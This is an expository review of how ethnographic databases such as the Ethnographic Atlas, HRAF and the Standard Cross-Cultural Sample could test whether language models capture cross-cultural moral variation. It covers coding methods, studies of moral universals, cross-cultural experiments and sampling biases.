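# Testing whether language models capture cross-cultural moral variation using ethnographic records

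## The question and the ethnographic databases

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. People in some societies wrote a great deal of that text, while people in others wrote hardly any. Most of what a model can learn about the second group comes from outsiders (missionaries, colonial officials, and anthropologists) who lived among them and wrote down what they saw. These descriptions make up the ethnographic record. Since the 1930s, researchers have indexed parts of it by subject and turned parts of it into tables showing, among other things, what hundreds of societies permitted and forbade. In principle, researchers could check a language model's answers against these tables to learn whose moral norms it has absorbed from its training text and how much it knows about other societies' norms.

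Societies differ a lot in their norms on sex before marriage. The Ethnographic Atlas, the best-known of these tables, has a column for how each society treated premarital sex by women. Gray (1998), in *Ethnographic Atlas Codebook*, gives the counts for 1,267 societies. Of these, 146 insisted on virginity, and 205 freely permitted premarital sex, even if a pregnancy followed. Another 114 prohibited it but censured it only weakly, 52 allowed it and censured only a pregnancy, 10 had some form of trial marriage, and 47 married daughters off so early that they had little chance to have premarital sex. The other 693 have no entry. The news site PsyPost, reporting on research by the zoologist Gabriel Šafa and colleagues, gives examples of some of these categories: the Romans relied on very early marriage to ensure virginity, while Southern Bantu peoples and Haitians allowed premarital sex but punished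 women who became pregnant.

If someone asks a language model whether premarital sex is wrong and names no society, the model might well reply that this is a personal matter for consenting adults. That reply is a moral position, even though it sounds neutral, and it is much closer to the 205 societies than to the 146. But if the question is what Haitian villagers thought about premarital sex a century ago, the model's own leaning should not affect its answer, which should depend only on whether it has the facts.

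### Three meanings of "capturing" moral variation

The second prompt is a society-named prompt, meaning that it asks what people in a stated society think or do. It tests coverage, which is how accurately a model can report the norms of different societies, and for how many of them. A model with wide coverage would classify the Romans and the Haitians correctly, and also a people described by only one or two fieldworkers. Raw accuracy can mislead, because a model with no information about any society could always answer "freely permitted" and be right about 205 of the 574 societies with an entry, or 36 percent.

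The first prompt elicits the model's default profile, which is the set of moral judgments it gives when the prompt names no society. This profile can be closer to some societies' norms than to others', but it can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a claim about Haiti can. The usual worry is that it is closest to the norms of the populations psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These are the people psychologists have studied most, and they are a small and in many respects unusual part of humanity.

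A model can also capture or miss moral variation when it does a task for someone. For example, a student might want help with a letter telling her grandparents that she is moving in with her boyfriend. She hasn't asked about norms, but if her family comes from a place where people insist on virginity, a good draft needs to take that into account. The model has to infer this from whatever hints she gives, without assuming from her surname what she and her grandparents believe.

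Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A historian of Rome can explain Roman marriage without sharing Roman views of it, and a model can likewise know a great deal about many societies while its default profile matches one part of the world. A model's default judgments could also happen to resemble those of a Pacific island it knows nothing about. A developer could presumably shift the default profile by training the model to answer differently, without teaching it any new facts about any society. And a model that would pass an examination on premarital norms may still write the student a casual letter that starts a family argument, because the examination questions name the society and the student didn't mention it. Readers of a study that reports that a model does or doesn't capture cultural differences therefore need to know which of the three it measured.

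### From a field description to a code

An ethnography is a written account of how a people lives, usually by someone who stayed with them, watched, took part and asked questions. One such account, published by the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, describes a courtship custom called *ngweko* in Ngeca, a Kikuyu community in Kenya. Older girls in the age-grade system taught the custom's rules to novices. By the time of the study, that system had broken down and nobody was left to teach them. Premarital pregnancy, rare under the old system, was no longer unusual. Young people found partners at school instead of through their age sets, and by 1970 both they and their parents considered secondary school necessary for success.

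A researcher who wants to compare premarital norms across the world first has to find passages like this one. A keyword search isn't enough, because one ethnographer may write only "ngweko" and the next will use another local term. At the Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), a research organisation at Yale, trained indexers therefore read ethnographies and label each paragraph by subject. Fischer and Ember, in *Big Data and Research Opportunities Using HRAF Databases*, illustrate the scheme with housing. Ethnographers of the Navajo write "hogan", and others write "hut", "tent" or "pit-house", so the indexers file all such paragraphs under "Dwellings", number 342, within the broader class of structures. The full list, the Outline of Cultural Materials, has more than 700 of these subjects. Its compilers first tried to derive the list from theory but found that hard, so they built it by trial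 and error from what ethnographers had written about. The Ngeca passage would belong under premarital sex relations, and probably also under age grades and education.

Coding replaces the ethnographer's own words with a single value from a fixed set of categories. The researcher draws up the categories, reads the relevant paragraphs for one society, and assigns that society a value. At least two of the Atlas's categories could fit *ngweko*. "Allowed, censured only if pregnancy results" looks close, but a coder who gave more weight to the rules that older girls enforced might choose "prohibited but weakly censured". The date also matters, because the custom in its traditional form differed from the situation around 1970. The table records the coder's decision as one digit and omits the older girls' role, the schools and the change over time.

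Coding ethnographic texts is slow when the concept is broad. Fischer and Ember describe a project to rate how "tight" or "loose" cultures are, that is, how strong their norms are and how severely people punish those who break them. The evidence was scattered under headings such as offences, sexuality, marriage, gender and child-rearing, and coders sometimes read for a week before they could rate one society. How often two coders agree after reading the same pages also matters to anyone who wants to grade a model against their ratings.

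### The collections

HRAF's indexed texts are now online as eHRAF World Cultures. In 2021 the collection held roughly 750,000 pages from 6,500 documents on 330 societies, past and present, according to HRAF's *iKLEWS* project page. It is a library of texts with few ready-made codes, designed to let researchers gather everything that different observers wrote about one subject in one society. The amount of text can be daunting. The category for dwellings alone returned almost 20,000 paragraphs when Fischer and Ember described it. The basic unit is the paragraph, which is attached to a named culture, and one culture's file may mix several periods and places.

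The Ethnographic Atlas is a table in which each row is a society and each column a practice. The anthropologist George Peter Murdock published it in instalments in the journal *Ethnology* from 1962. The current digital version, *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (Murdock, Textor and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,291 societies, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to states with complex farming economies. *D-PLACE* (Kirby, Gray and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Atlas covers more than 90 practices, with an emphasis on kinship and marriage. It dates the entries for 69 percent of the societies to between 1900 and 1950, 25 percent to the nineteenth century, and only 2 percent to after 1950. The Atlas therefore describes preindustrial life, as intended by its compilers, who wanted scholars to be able to compare customs across as much of the world as possible.

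Few of its columns concern moral judgment as such. The one on premarital sex does, and the one on cousin marriage comes close because it records a rule about what people may do. In Gray's counts, 117 societies let a person marry any first cousin and 272 ruled out first and second cousins. Another column records whether people believed in a high god who supported human morality, as they did in 181 societies. Many of the rest cover matters such as crops, house shapes and which sex makes pottery.

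A large sample of societies may contain only a handful of independent cases, because neighbouring peoples often share customs through common ancestry or borrowing. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and it is the main reason the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample exists. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, reviewed more than 1,250 societies, grouped near-duplicates of their neighbours, and merged the groups into about 200 provinces. They took one society from nearly every province, usually the one with the best descriptions, and dropped some provinces that were too similar to others. That left 186 societies, with between 28 and 34 in each of six world regions. Most are preindustrial, and a few are ancient, including the Babylonians at the end of Hammurabi's reign and the Romans of the early empire.

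Murdock and White also wanted scholars to use a common list of societies. Until then each scholar had picked their own sample, and the samples overlapped so little that nobody could check one study's findings against another's. With a common list, each new set of codes could be combined with the earlier ones. The plan worked, and *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (Murdock and White, 2025) has 574 variables under the theme of gender, 352 under childhood, 75 under warfare and 20 under sexual practices. It has no theme for morality, so anyone looking for moral norms has to collect them from the other themes.

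Murdock and White tied each society in this sample to a particular date and place, typically the community where the main ethnographer had done the most intensive fieldwork, so "Chinese" or "Russians" in the table stands for one locality in one period. Murdock warned users of a later set of codes, on food and its transport and storage, that a village without banks or improved highways could badly misrepresent a country like Japan or Turkey. The same caution must apply to treating a village's morals as those of a whole country.

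Seshat is a databank founded in 2011 by historians and social scientists to test theories about how large and complex societies developed, and how farming, war and religion were involved. Its unit is the polity, meaning a state, chiefdom or other political community between given dates. According to *An Introduction to Seshat* (2018), its coverage runs from the Neolithic Revolution to the Industrial Revolution. Seshat's site lists 26,068 records on 77 variables of social complexity, for 619 polities. Most of these variables are things like roads, legal codes and postal stations. Human sacrifice, one of the few entries with an obvious moral side, is recorded as present in the last phase of Monte Albán in Mexico (900 to 1520), absent in late Qing China (1796 to 1912), and unknown for Koktepe in Central Asia (750 to 600 BCE). The team publishes its better-checked data in periodic snapshots,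 and Seshat's *Data* page lists Polaris-2026 as the newest. Seshat is the only collection here that has already been made into a large test of language models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI models in the sciences, gives the test's size as about 36,000 data points.

D-PLACE, the Database of Places, Language, Culture and Environment, is a website that publishes several of the coded tables together, including the Atlas and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. It opened in 2016 with over 1,400 societies and now has more than 2,000, according to D-PLACE's *Data Sources*. D-PLACE defines a society as a group of people who share a language and a cultural identity at a given place and time. The site links each society to a location, a climate and a position in a family tree of languages, so that researchers can ask whether two societies are alike because of where they live or because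 they share ancestors. It also restores the sources behind each entry and the coders' comments on difficult decisions, which early digital copies of the Atlas had lost.

The site does not merge the tables, a choice Kirby and colleagues justify with the example of the Pumé of Venezuela. The Atlas shows the Pumé getting about half their living from crops and pigs. A second table, which the archaeologist Lewis Binford compiled, shows them living entirely from hunting, gathering and fishing. Neither table is mistaken, because Murdock relied on a description of Pumé along a river and Binford mostly on work with Pumé of the savanna. A language model asked about "the Pumé" could give the answer in one table and be marked wrong against the other.

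### What the ethnographic tables add to surveys

Opinion surveys are a better source than ethnographic records for what people think about premarital sex today. They cover many countries, and *Cross-National Variation in Attitudes to Premarital Sex* (2018) used such comparisons to test whether acceptance rises with economic development and with women's paid work. Surveys also have large advantages for testing language models. They record individual answers, so they show how much people within a country disagree, whereas an Atlas entry gives a single value for a whole society. The answers also come from the people themselves rather than a visitor.

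Surveys seldom reach small-scale societies. A national sample of Kenya or Venezuela includes few members of any one minority people and reports their answers under the country's name. Surveys also cannot cover ways of life that ended before pollsters arrived, such as that of the Kikuyu before their age grades broke down. Today's respondents have lived with schools, states, world religions and mass media, which have probably made their answers more alike than their great-grandparents' would have been. A test of how wide a range of human moralities a model has any grasp of would therefore miss much of that range if it covered only modern countries.

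Of the three meanings of capturing variation, the ethnographic tables are best suited to testing coverage, since each entry can become a prompt that names a society and has a recorded answer. They can also show which societies a default profile resembles, though only on the norms that researchers chose to code. They would give the student almost no help with her letter and could do harm, because an entry about her ancestors' village in 1920 is a poor guide to what her grandparents believe now. Even the test of coverage remains mostly an idea, since no published study appears to have scored a language model on the moral variables of the Atlas or the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample.

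## What ethnographies show about moral agreement and difference

A test of coverage needs questions that different societies answer differently. Yet the researchers who have searched ethnographies most widely for moral values came back reporting agreement. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, wanted to test a theory they call morality-as-cooperation. On this theory, moral rules are solutions to the problems people face when they could all gain by cooperating. Game theorists call these situations non-zero-sum, because one person's gain need not be another's loss. There are several kinds, and Curry and colleagues matched them with seven behaviours that people everywhere ought to consider good:

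- helping kin, because genes spread when they benefit copies of themselves in relatives;
- helping your group, because people who coordinate can do things that none could do alone;
- reciprocating, which covers returning favours and also taking revenge, because exchange collapses if cheats go unpunished;
- being brave, because a show of strength can settle a conflict without a fight to the death;
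- deferring to superiors, because the weaker side also saves itself a fight by giving way;
- dividing a disputed resource, because both sides usually do better with a share than with a feud;
- respecting prior possession, because "whoever had it first keeps it" also prevents fights.

The theory would be in trouble if some society considered one of these behaviours bad in itself.

### Sixty societies, read by hand

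Curry and colleagues looked for such a society in eHRAF World Cultures, using its Probability Sample Files, a random sample of 60 societies stratified by region. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and was studied by at least one trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. They took every paragraph that HRAF's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", then searched the rest of the archive using other subject headings and keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

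Curry and Mullins each read all the paragraphs, coded whether the text presented each of the seven behaviours as morally good, bad, or neither, and then compared their codes. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs in which they had found something relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It was highest for property, at 0.75, and very low for dividing disputed resources, at 0.14, because the third coder had counted any praise of sharing, while the other two had counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

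That left 962 observations, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described people there approving of respect for property, so even Chuuk does not count as having rejected one of the seven behaviours.

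The coders found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping kin in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and dividing a disputed resource in 9. All seven values appeared in every region, except that dividing disputed resources did not appear in Central America. Curry and colleagues found no significant difference between regions in how often the values appeared, but with only nine to eleven societies in each region, they could have missed small or moderate differences.

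Curry and colleagues think that a missing value usually means an ethnographer didn't mention it. The more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven values they found there (a correlation of 0.43). This seems right, so the gaps aren't evidence that a society lacked a value.

The coding rules made positive results easy to get. A coder could count a behaviour as good if the text called it right, virtuous or a duty, but also if it merely contained the words "family loyalty" or "property rights". An ethnographer can use those phrases without having heard anyone praise the behaviour. However, when coders disagreed, it was always about whether a paragraph showed approval or no moral judgement, never about whether it showed disapproval. Stricter rules would have reduced the 961 positive results, but would be unlikely to have revealed many societies that despise bravery or think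 it wrong to help a brother.

### 256 societies, counted by machine

Curry and colleagues stopped at 60 societies because reading by hand takes so long. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) analyzed the whole HRAF collection with a program that counts how many words in a text belong to given lists. They drew up fourteen lists, one of virtue words and one of vice words for each of the seven values. For example, "split the difference" is a fairness virtue and "carjack" is a property vice. They started with suggestions from themselves and five colleagues, then added words from WordNet, a database that links English words to synonyms, opposites and related terms. They had to remove many unsuitable additions, such as synonyms for "penis", which WordNet lists as one meaning of "member".

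They applied the lists to 9,653 paragraphs filed under "Ethics", which covered 256 societies. Another 75 societies in the collection had no such paragraphs. Each paragraph's score for a value was the percentage of its words on the relevant lists, and most scores were zero.

Alfano and colleagues checked the dictionary by testing how well its word scores predicted the human codes in 2,436 paragraphs that the earlier team had coded by hand. For each value, the matching word list was the best predictor of the hand code. The predictions were right about 80 percent of the time, but labeling every paragraph as having no family values would have been right 94 percent of the time for that value. The human coders had found family values in 138 paragraphs. The dictionary flagged 110 of these and missed 28, but it also flagged 469 paragraphs in which the coders had found no family values. Kappa, which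 corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. The word lists predict the human codes better than chance, but most of the paragraphs they flag are false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when the results are grouped by society. Across the original 60 societies, the dictionary detected bravery in 92 percent, while human readers found it in 53 percent. For dividing disputed resources, the figures were 58 percent and 15 percent. Part of the gap for bravery comes from a change of definition, since the new list also includes words for generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is probably about the same size in the 196 new societies, because the word scores there were similar. If so, the seven values are about as common in those societies as in the first 60. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the error staying constant across societies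 that nobody has coded by hand.

A larger sample of paragraphs also showed differences between regions. Words for heroism made up 0.91 percent of the text on European societies and 0.27 percent of the text on North American ones. Deference words were most common in Oceania (0.38 percent) and least common in South America (0.13 percent), and family words ranged from 1.13 percent in Asia to 0.67 percent in South America. Among subsistence types, heroism words were most common for pastoralists (0.78 percent) and family words for intensive farmers (1.26 percent), while reciprocity words did not differ significantly. These differences are small compared with the variation between paragraphs, of which region explained at most about 6 percent and subsistence about 2 percent.

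It's also unclear how far the differences reflect what people value and how far they reflect what ethnographers chose to record. Property words were rarest in societies with a commercial economy, at 0.04 percent, compared with 0.15 percent or more everywhere else. People in commercial economies presumably care about property at least as much as hunter-gatherers do, so ethnographers working there probably wrote about it under other headings. Likewise, the European texts include accounts of Greek shepherds and Montenegrin feuds, so the high score for heroism may partly reflect which Europeans anthropologists chose to study.

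Nor can a word count tell praise from blame. As Alfano and colleagues point out, "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad" would get the same score. Their study therefore extends the earlier finding about how widespread the seven values are, but adds nothing to the finding that people approve of them. (They began in 2020, and suggest that later researchers use language models instead of word lists.)

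The researchers read some of the flagged paragraphs themselves and found cases that a score would hide. An ethnographer of the !Kung San of southern Africa wrote that the !Kung placed no value on fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive manhood, and that their heroes were healers. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal and admired a daring theft by a young man. Two ethnographers of the Navajo contradicted each other. One wrote that the Navajo carefully balanced debts and favours, and the other that they felt no moral obligation to return a gift.

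### What universal praise leaves open

Even if people in every society consider all seven behaviours good, they could still disagree about almost any particular case, because they may differ on how important each value is, whom it protects, and which one gives way when two conflict.

The coding recorded only whether a value was present, so a people who mention courage now and then is coded the same as the Maasai, among whom the ideal warrior sacrifices himself in battle. Curry and colleagues accept this limit. From their reading, they had the impression that societies differed in whether family came before group, and that some peoples felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others put the peace of the group first.

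Recording that a society holds a value can also hide differences in the value's scope. The codebook defines respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least". By that definition, a Bedouin who would never rob a neighbour but takes pride in driving off an enemy's cattle respects property, and so does someone who thinks all theft is wrong. Curry and colleagues also noticed considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so a slave-owning society and one that abhors slavery could both count as respecting property.

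People who share the same values can reach opposite verdicts when those values conflict. In a comment published with the article, the philosopher David Wong gives the example of a father who has stolen a sheep. Confucius said that a son should not report him. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family and disapproved of theft. Curry and colleagues had found 18 passages in which two of the seven values clashed, nine of them about family against group. They did not count these as exceptions because the texts presented a dilemma between two goods and didn't call either of them bad.

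People who share a value, such as fairness, can still disagree about what it requires. In another comment, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other thought it fairer to split it equally.

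Curry and colleagues reply that the theory predicts this variation. People who face different problems of cooperation should rank the values differently. For instance, a people who deal mostly with relatives and neighbours should care more about kin and group than about fairness to strangers. Curry and colleagues say they couldn't test this because their sources showed only whether a value was present. As for conflicts, the theory allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it defeats some larger form of cooperation. For example, they may condemn bank robbers' loyalty to each other.

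This second part of the reply makes the theory harder to refute. If people condemn one of the seven behaviours, a defender can usually find a larger cooperative good that outweighs it, as Curry and colleagues do when they explain the admired thieves of Chuuk by the value of showing dominance. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, said he was unsure what would count against the theory. He also pointed out that people everywhere moralise sex, though none of the seven behaviours is specifically about sex. Curry and colleagues answer that sexual morals may solve problems of cooperation about sex. Premarital sex, for example, can threaten the long-term partnerships in which people raise children. That may be right, but the societies in the Ethnographic Atlas differed widely over premarital sex, and the theory doesn't yet predict which were strict and which permissive.

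### Asking people directly

Psychologists and anthropologists have also looked for differences by asking people in many places the same question. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In one story a man took someone else's bag, and in others he poisoned a well, hit somebody or broke a food taboo. Some listeners were told that he acted on purpose or had a motive, and others were told that it was an accident or that he had every reason not to do it. Listeners then used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

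Across all ten societies, intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher by five. It multiplied them by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In another set of stories, one man hit another for various reasons. People in all ten societies largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. A sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not excuse him in any of the societies.

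Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere give some weight to the reasons for an act, but that societies differ in how much weight they give and for which wrongs. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubted that the terms for "bad", "on purpose" and "punishment" have nearly the same meanings across ten languages. The Yasawans had given nearly the same mild rating to every story in the first set, and he suspected that they simply thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas almost everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Sperber cites earlier fieldwork showing that villagers there find it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from someone in the village.

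The team had chosen to compare many societies with the same stories, knowing that this would leave the reasons for the differences unexplained. Replying in the comments below the post, Barrett granted that "some, much, or all" of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, which is a big concession for a paper with "fundamental variation" in its title. Still, Sperber's suspicion about the middle of the scale can't fully explain the results, because the same Yasawans did distinguish between excuses when they judged the man who hit someone. Comparing two answers from the same people, as here, is less vulnerable to translation problems than comparing Yasawa with Los Angeles.

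Barrett later shifted his emphasis from differences between societies to differences between situations. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that there is no good evidence of a society that ignores intentions in all its moral judgements. In the ten-society data, the weight of intention varied about as much between kinds of wrong as between societies. Americans also ignore intentions in some cases, such as when they judge a driver who broke the speed limit without noticing. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report both attitudes among the same people in Madagascar, who expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket, however, they ask whether it was an accident. If it was, an apology and repayment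 are enough, while deliberate damage leads to a village assembly and a fine.

Distance affects moral judgment as well. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, described seven serious wrongs to 237 adults, among them wife-beating, rape, and bribing a witness so that an innocent person is punished. The participants lived in five small-scale societies, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and California. They rated each act, then rated it again as if a local authority had said it was not bad, as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven places people judged the distant and long-past wrongs less severely, though they still didn't consider them acceptable. An authority's approval clearly affected judgments in four places. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments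 the most and the Yasawans the least, with the Californians in between.

Some participants may have answered the later questions with what they assumed people in that other time or place would think. Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely because the discount varied a lot between wrongs. If they are right, even a simple question like "Do the people of this village think stealing is wrong?" is incomplete without details of who stole from whom, and where.

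### Questions that can tell societies apart

A test made from the 962 observations of cooperative behaviour would ask a language model, for example, whether the Garo of India think it good to return a favour or whether the Bemba of Zambia think it good to respect their elders. A model that always answered "good" would score 99.9 percent without knowing anything about either society. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each answer category, so that always giving the most common answer earns no credit. Using it wouldn't fix the problem, because the "bad" category contains only one observation. The test also couldn't treat gaps in the records as "no" answers and penalize a model for saying that the Somali value fairness, because a gap may only mean that the ethnographers were studying something else.

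A test of moral variation has to use variables on which societies differ. Curry and colleagues collected several such variables from the codes for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample before they began their own search, and Barrett and Saxe report two that Curtin and colleagues coded from HRAF texts in 2020. The table lists these with the Atlas's column on premarital sex.

| Variable | Societies with a code | How they divide | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
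|---|---|---|---|
| Premarital sex by women | 574 | six categories; 205 freely permitted it, 146 insisted on virginity | 36% |
| Loyalty within the ethnic group | 86 | middle to high in 45 | 52% |
| Vengeance by a kin group | 168 | legitimate in 90 (a moral imperative in 38) | 54% |
| Strict liability, usually for killing | 38 | some such norm in 16 | 58% |
| Individual revenge | 80 | prescribed in 48 | 60% |
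| Collective guilt | 71 | present in 45 | 63% |
| Loyalty to the wider society | 84 | moderate to very high in 60 | 71% |
| Private property | 84 | recognised in 70 | 83% |
| Loyalty to the local community | 83 | moderate to very high in 77 | 93% |

The top rows are much more useful for testing a model than the bottom ones. A model can get 93 percent on loyalty to the local community by assuming that people everywhere are loyal to their neighbours. No general assumption works nearly as well for vengeance, because the model needs to know whether a particular people thought a dead man's brothers were entitled to kill in return. Vengeance also shows that societies can agree on a broad value and still differ sharply over a practice that falls under it. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and they found reciprocity praised in 43 societies and condemned in none. Yet kin-group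 vengeance was not legitimate in 78 of the 168 societies coded for it.

Some of these variables are only loosely moral. The loyalty ratings describe how loyal people were, not how wrong they thought disloyalty was. The codes for vengeance and premarital sex come closer to moral judgments, since they record what people permitted or required. Curry and colleagues give the same variable number, 704, for both revenge and private property, so one of the two is presumably a mistake, and a test-maker should check both in the codebook.

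The entries on liability and guilt also need careful wording. Strict liability here means that people demanded the same punishment or payment whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. Curtin and colleagues classed the Kikuyu of Kenya as having such a norm for killings. Barrett and Saxe object to treating this as a fact about Kikuyu morality in general, since the Kikuyu also judged one another by inner qualities such as honesty and temperance. A model would be right to answer that the Kikuyu cared about intentions, but a carelessly worded test would mark that answer wrong. The question should be whether the Kikuyu treated an accidental killing like a deliberate one.

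## Which societies the record includes and leaves out

Kin-group vengeance was legitimate in 90 of the 168 societies coded for it, but this doesn't show that about half of human societies accept it, because the 168 are not a random sample. Each is in the table because somebody wrote a good description of it and a researcher later picked it, and many of them share a common origin or are neighbours. A language-model test built from these tables would have the same limits, since it could cover only the societies in them.

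### How a society got into the tables

Colonial rule made ethnographic fieldwork easier in some places than in others. British and French officials in Africa wanted to understand the peoples they governed, so some wrote ethnographies themselves and others gave anthropologists permission and money. In the western United States, anthropologists from universities and museums visited reservations in the early twentieth century and asked old people about life before the settlers came. Murdock and White's maps for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample show few societies on the Atlantic coasts of the United States and Brazil, because most of the indigenous cultures there had disappeared before anybody recorded them.

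Murdock and White tried not to favour English-speaking ethnographers, but the main authorities on 62 percent of their 186 societies were native English speakers. The main authority grew up speaking an African language in only two cases, although 28 of the societies are in sub-Saharan Africa. Murdock and White thought an early Chinese dynasty would probably have qualified for inclusion, but they couldn't read the sources.

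Database builders then filtered the descriptions for quality. The 1967 summary volume of Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas* contained 862 of the better-described societies, and the 1980 edition contained 563. A people known only from one thin report was unlikely to be included. Watts, Jackson and Arnison, who traced how such databases are made, starting with fieldwork, recommend that builders also record details of each source so that users can look for biases and adjust for them.

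The outcome is lopsided. The table compares the regional counts in Gray's codebook for the Atlas with those in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample.

| Region | Ethnographic Atlas | Standard Cross-Cultural Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 414 (33%) | 28 (15%) |
| North America | 286 (23%) | 33 (18%) |
| Pacific islands, Australia, Indonesia, Philippines | 168 (13%) | 31 (17%) |
| Europe, North Africa, Near East | 164 (13%) | 28 (15%) |
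| Rest of Asia | 126 (10%) | 34 (18%) |
| South and Central America, Caribbean | 109 (9%) | 32 (17%) |

One region has roughly half of the world's people but a tenth of the Atlas's societies. The contrast is sharper between smaller areas. The Atlas includes 67 societies from the Great Basin and Plateau, a thinly populated part of western North America, but only 25 from India and 15 from East Asia.

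The Atlas also covers Europe thinly, with only five societies from the north-west. Giuliano and Nunn (2018), in *Ancestral Characteristics of Modern Populations*, explain that Europeans had been writing about themselves for centuries, so scholars left their preindustrial customs to historians. The Atlas has no entry for the English or the French. It also has few for the peoples of the former Soviet Union, because the ethnographies were in Russian. Giuliano and Nunn filled some of the gaps with 44 extra groups, including Latvians, Estonians and Finns. Seventeen of the 44, including the English, came from a sample that Murdock published in 1957. He had dropped them from the Atlas because he had less information on them. Presumably historians had written about the English at length without covering the topics in his columns.

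Murdock and White also deliberately excluded the major colonising nations of Europe: the Belgians, Dutch, English, French, Germans, Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards. They assumed that these cultures had already left traces among the peoples they ruled or sent missionaries to. This choice is reasonable for studying human variety but awkward for studying language models. If a model's default profile is closest to English or German norms, a comparison with the 186 societies can't reveal it, and the best available match might be the Irish of 1932.

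Seshat, by contrast, leans toward larger societies, although its builders started from thirty areas across ten world regions. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research on the mathematical study of history, cites a finding that Seshat's polities tend to be larger and more politically complex than those in comparable databases. Adding Seshat to the Atlas would bring in more states but do little to cover small peoples whom no one described.

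Researchers can correct some imbalances by giving scarce cases more weight. *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model* shows how to do this when archives or field reports reveal only that certain groups exist. The correction depends on the groups with data resembling the missing ones. For example, if the missing peoples of the Brazilian coast had unusual views on vengeance, giving their inland neighbours more weight would not recover those views.

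### Societies, languages or people

Researchers have no complete list of societies to sample from, and they disagree about what such a list would include. Kirby and colleagues give the example of two Paiute groups in the western United States, one in Deep Springs Valley and the other in Fish Lake Valley. Murdock's Atlas lists them as one society, the Tunava, while Binford's table of hunter-gatherers lists them as two. The list would also depend on the date chosen, since one for 1900 would differ greatly from one for 1500. Most societies that have ever existed left no description. Murdock and White believed that a careful sample of about 200 societies would cover practically all the known and adequately described types of culture. They may be right, but their claim doesn't extend to types that nobody described.

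Languages are easier to count than societies, though their number is also disputed. Giuliano and Nunn matched some 7,500 language groups to about 1,300 societies from the Atlas and their other sources, so each society represented between five and six language groups on average. A sample that weighted languages equally would look quite different from the Atlas. New Guinea, for example, has 39 of the Atlas's societies, about 3 percent, but around a thousand languages, perhaps a seventh of the world's total.

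Counting people instead of societies can also change which moral views are in the majority. Of the 748 societies in the Atlas with a code for belief in a high god, 181 (24 percent) believed in one who supports morality. The rest had no reported high god, or one who took no interest in how people behaved. Belief in a moral high god is therefore a minority view if each society counts equally. It becomes the majority view if each person alive today counts equally, because more than half are Christians or Muslims, and both religions teach it.

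Part of the gap comes from time, since missionaries have converted many of the peoples in the Atlas since ethnographers described them. Giuliano and Nunn's method avoids mixing periods in this way. They took a map of languages, combined it with population estimates for squares about a kilometre wide, and linked each language group to an entry in the ethnographic tables. For each country they could then calculate

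share of people with trait = Σ (speakers of each language ÷ population) × (1 if the matched society had the trait, otherwise 0).

If 70 percent of a country's people speak languages whose matched societies believed in a moral high god, the country scores 0.7. This score describes the ancestors of people alive today, so it can differ from both the share of societies that held the belief and the share of people who hold it now. It also depends on the assumption that customs and languages pass down together, so a family that switched languages four generations ago is counted under the wrong ancestors.

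The right weighting depends on the question. Measuring how wide a range of moralities a language model can describe calls for weighting societies equally, so that a band of two hundred people counts as much as China. Estimating how many users will find that a model misunderstands their norms calls for weighting by population. An average over the Atlas's rows suits neither purpose well, because it gives extra weight to the regions ethnographers preferred to visit.

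### Galton's problem

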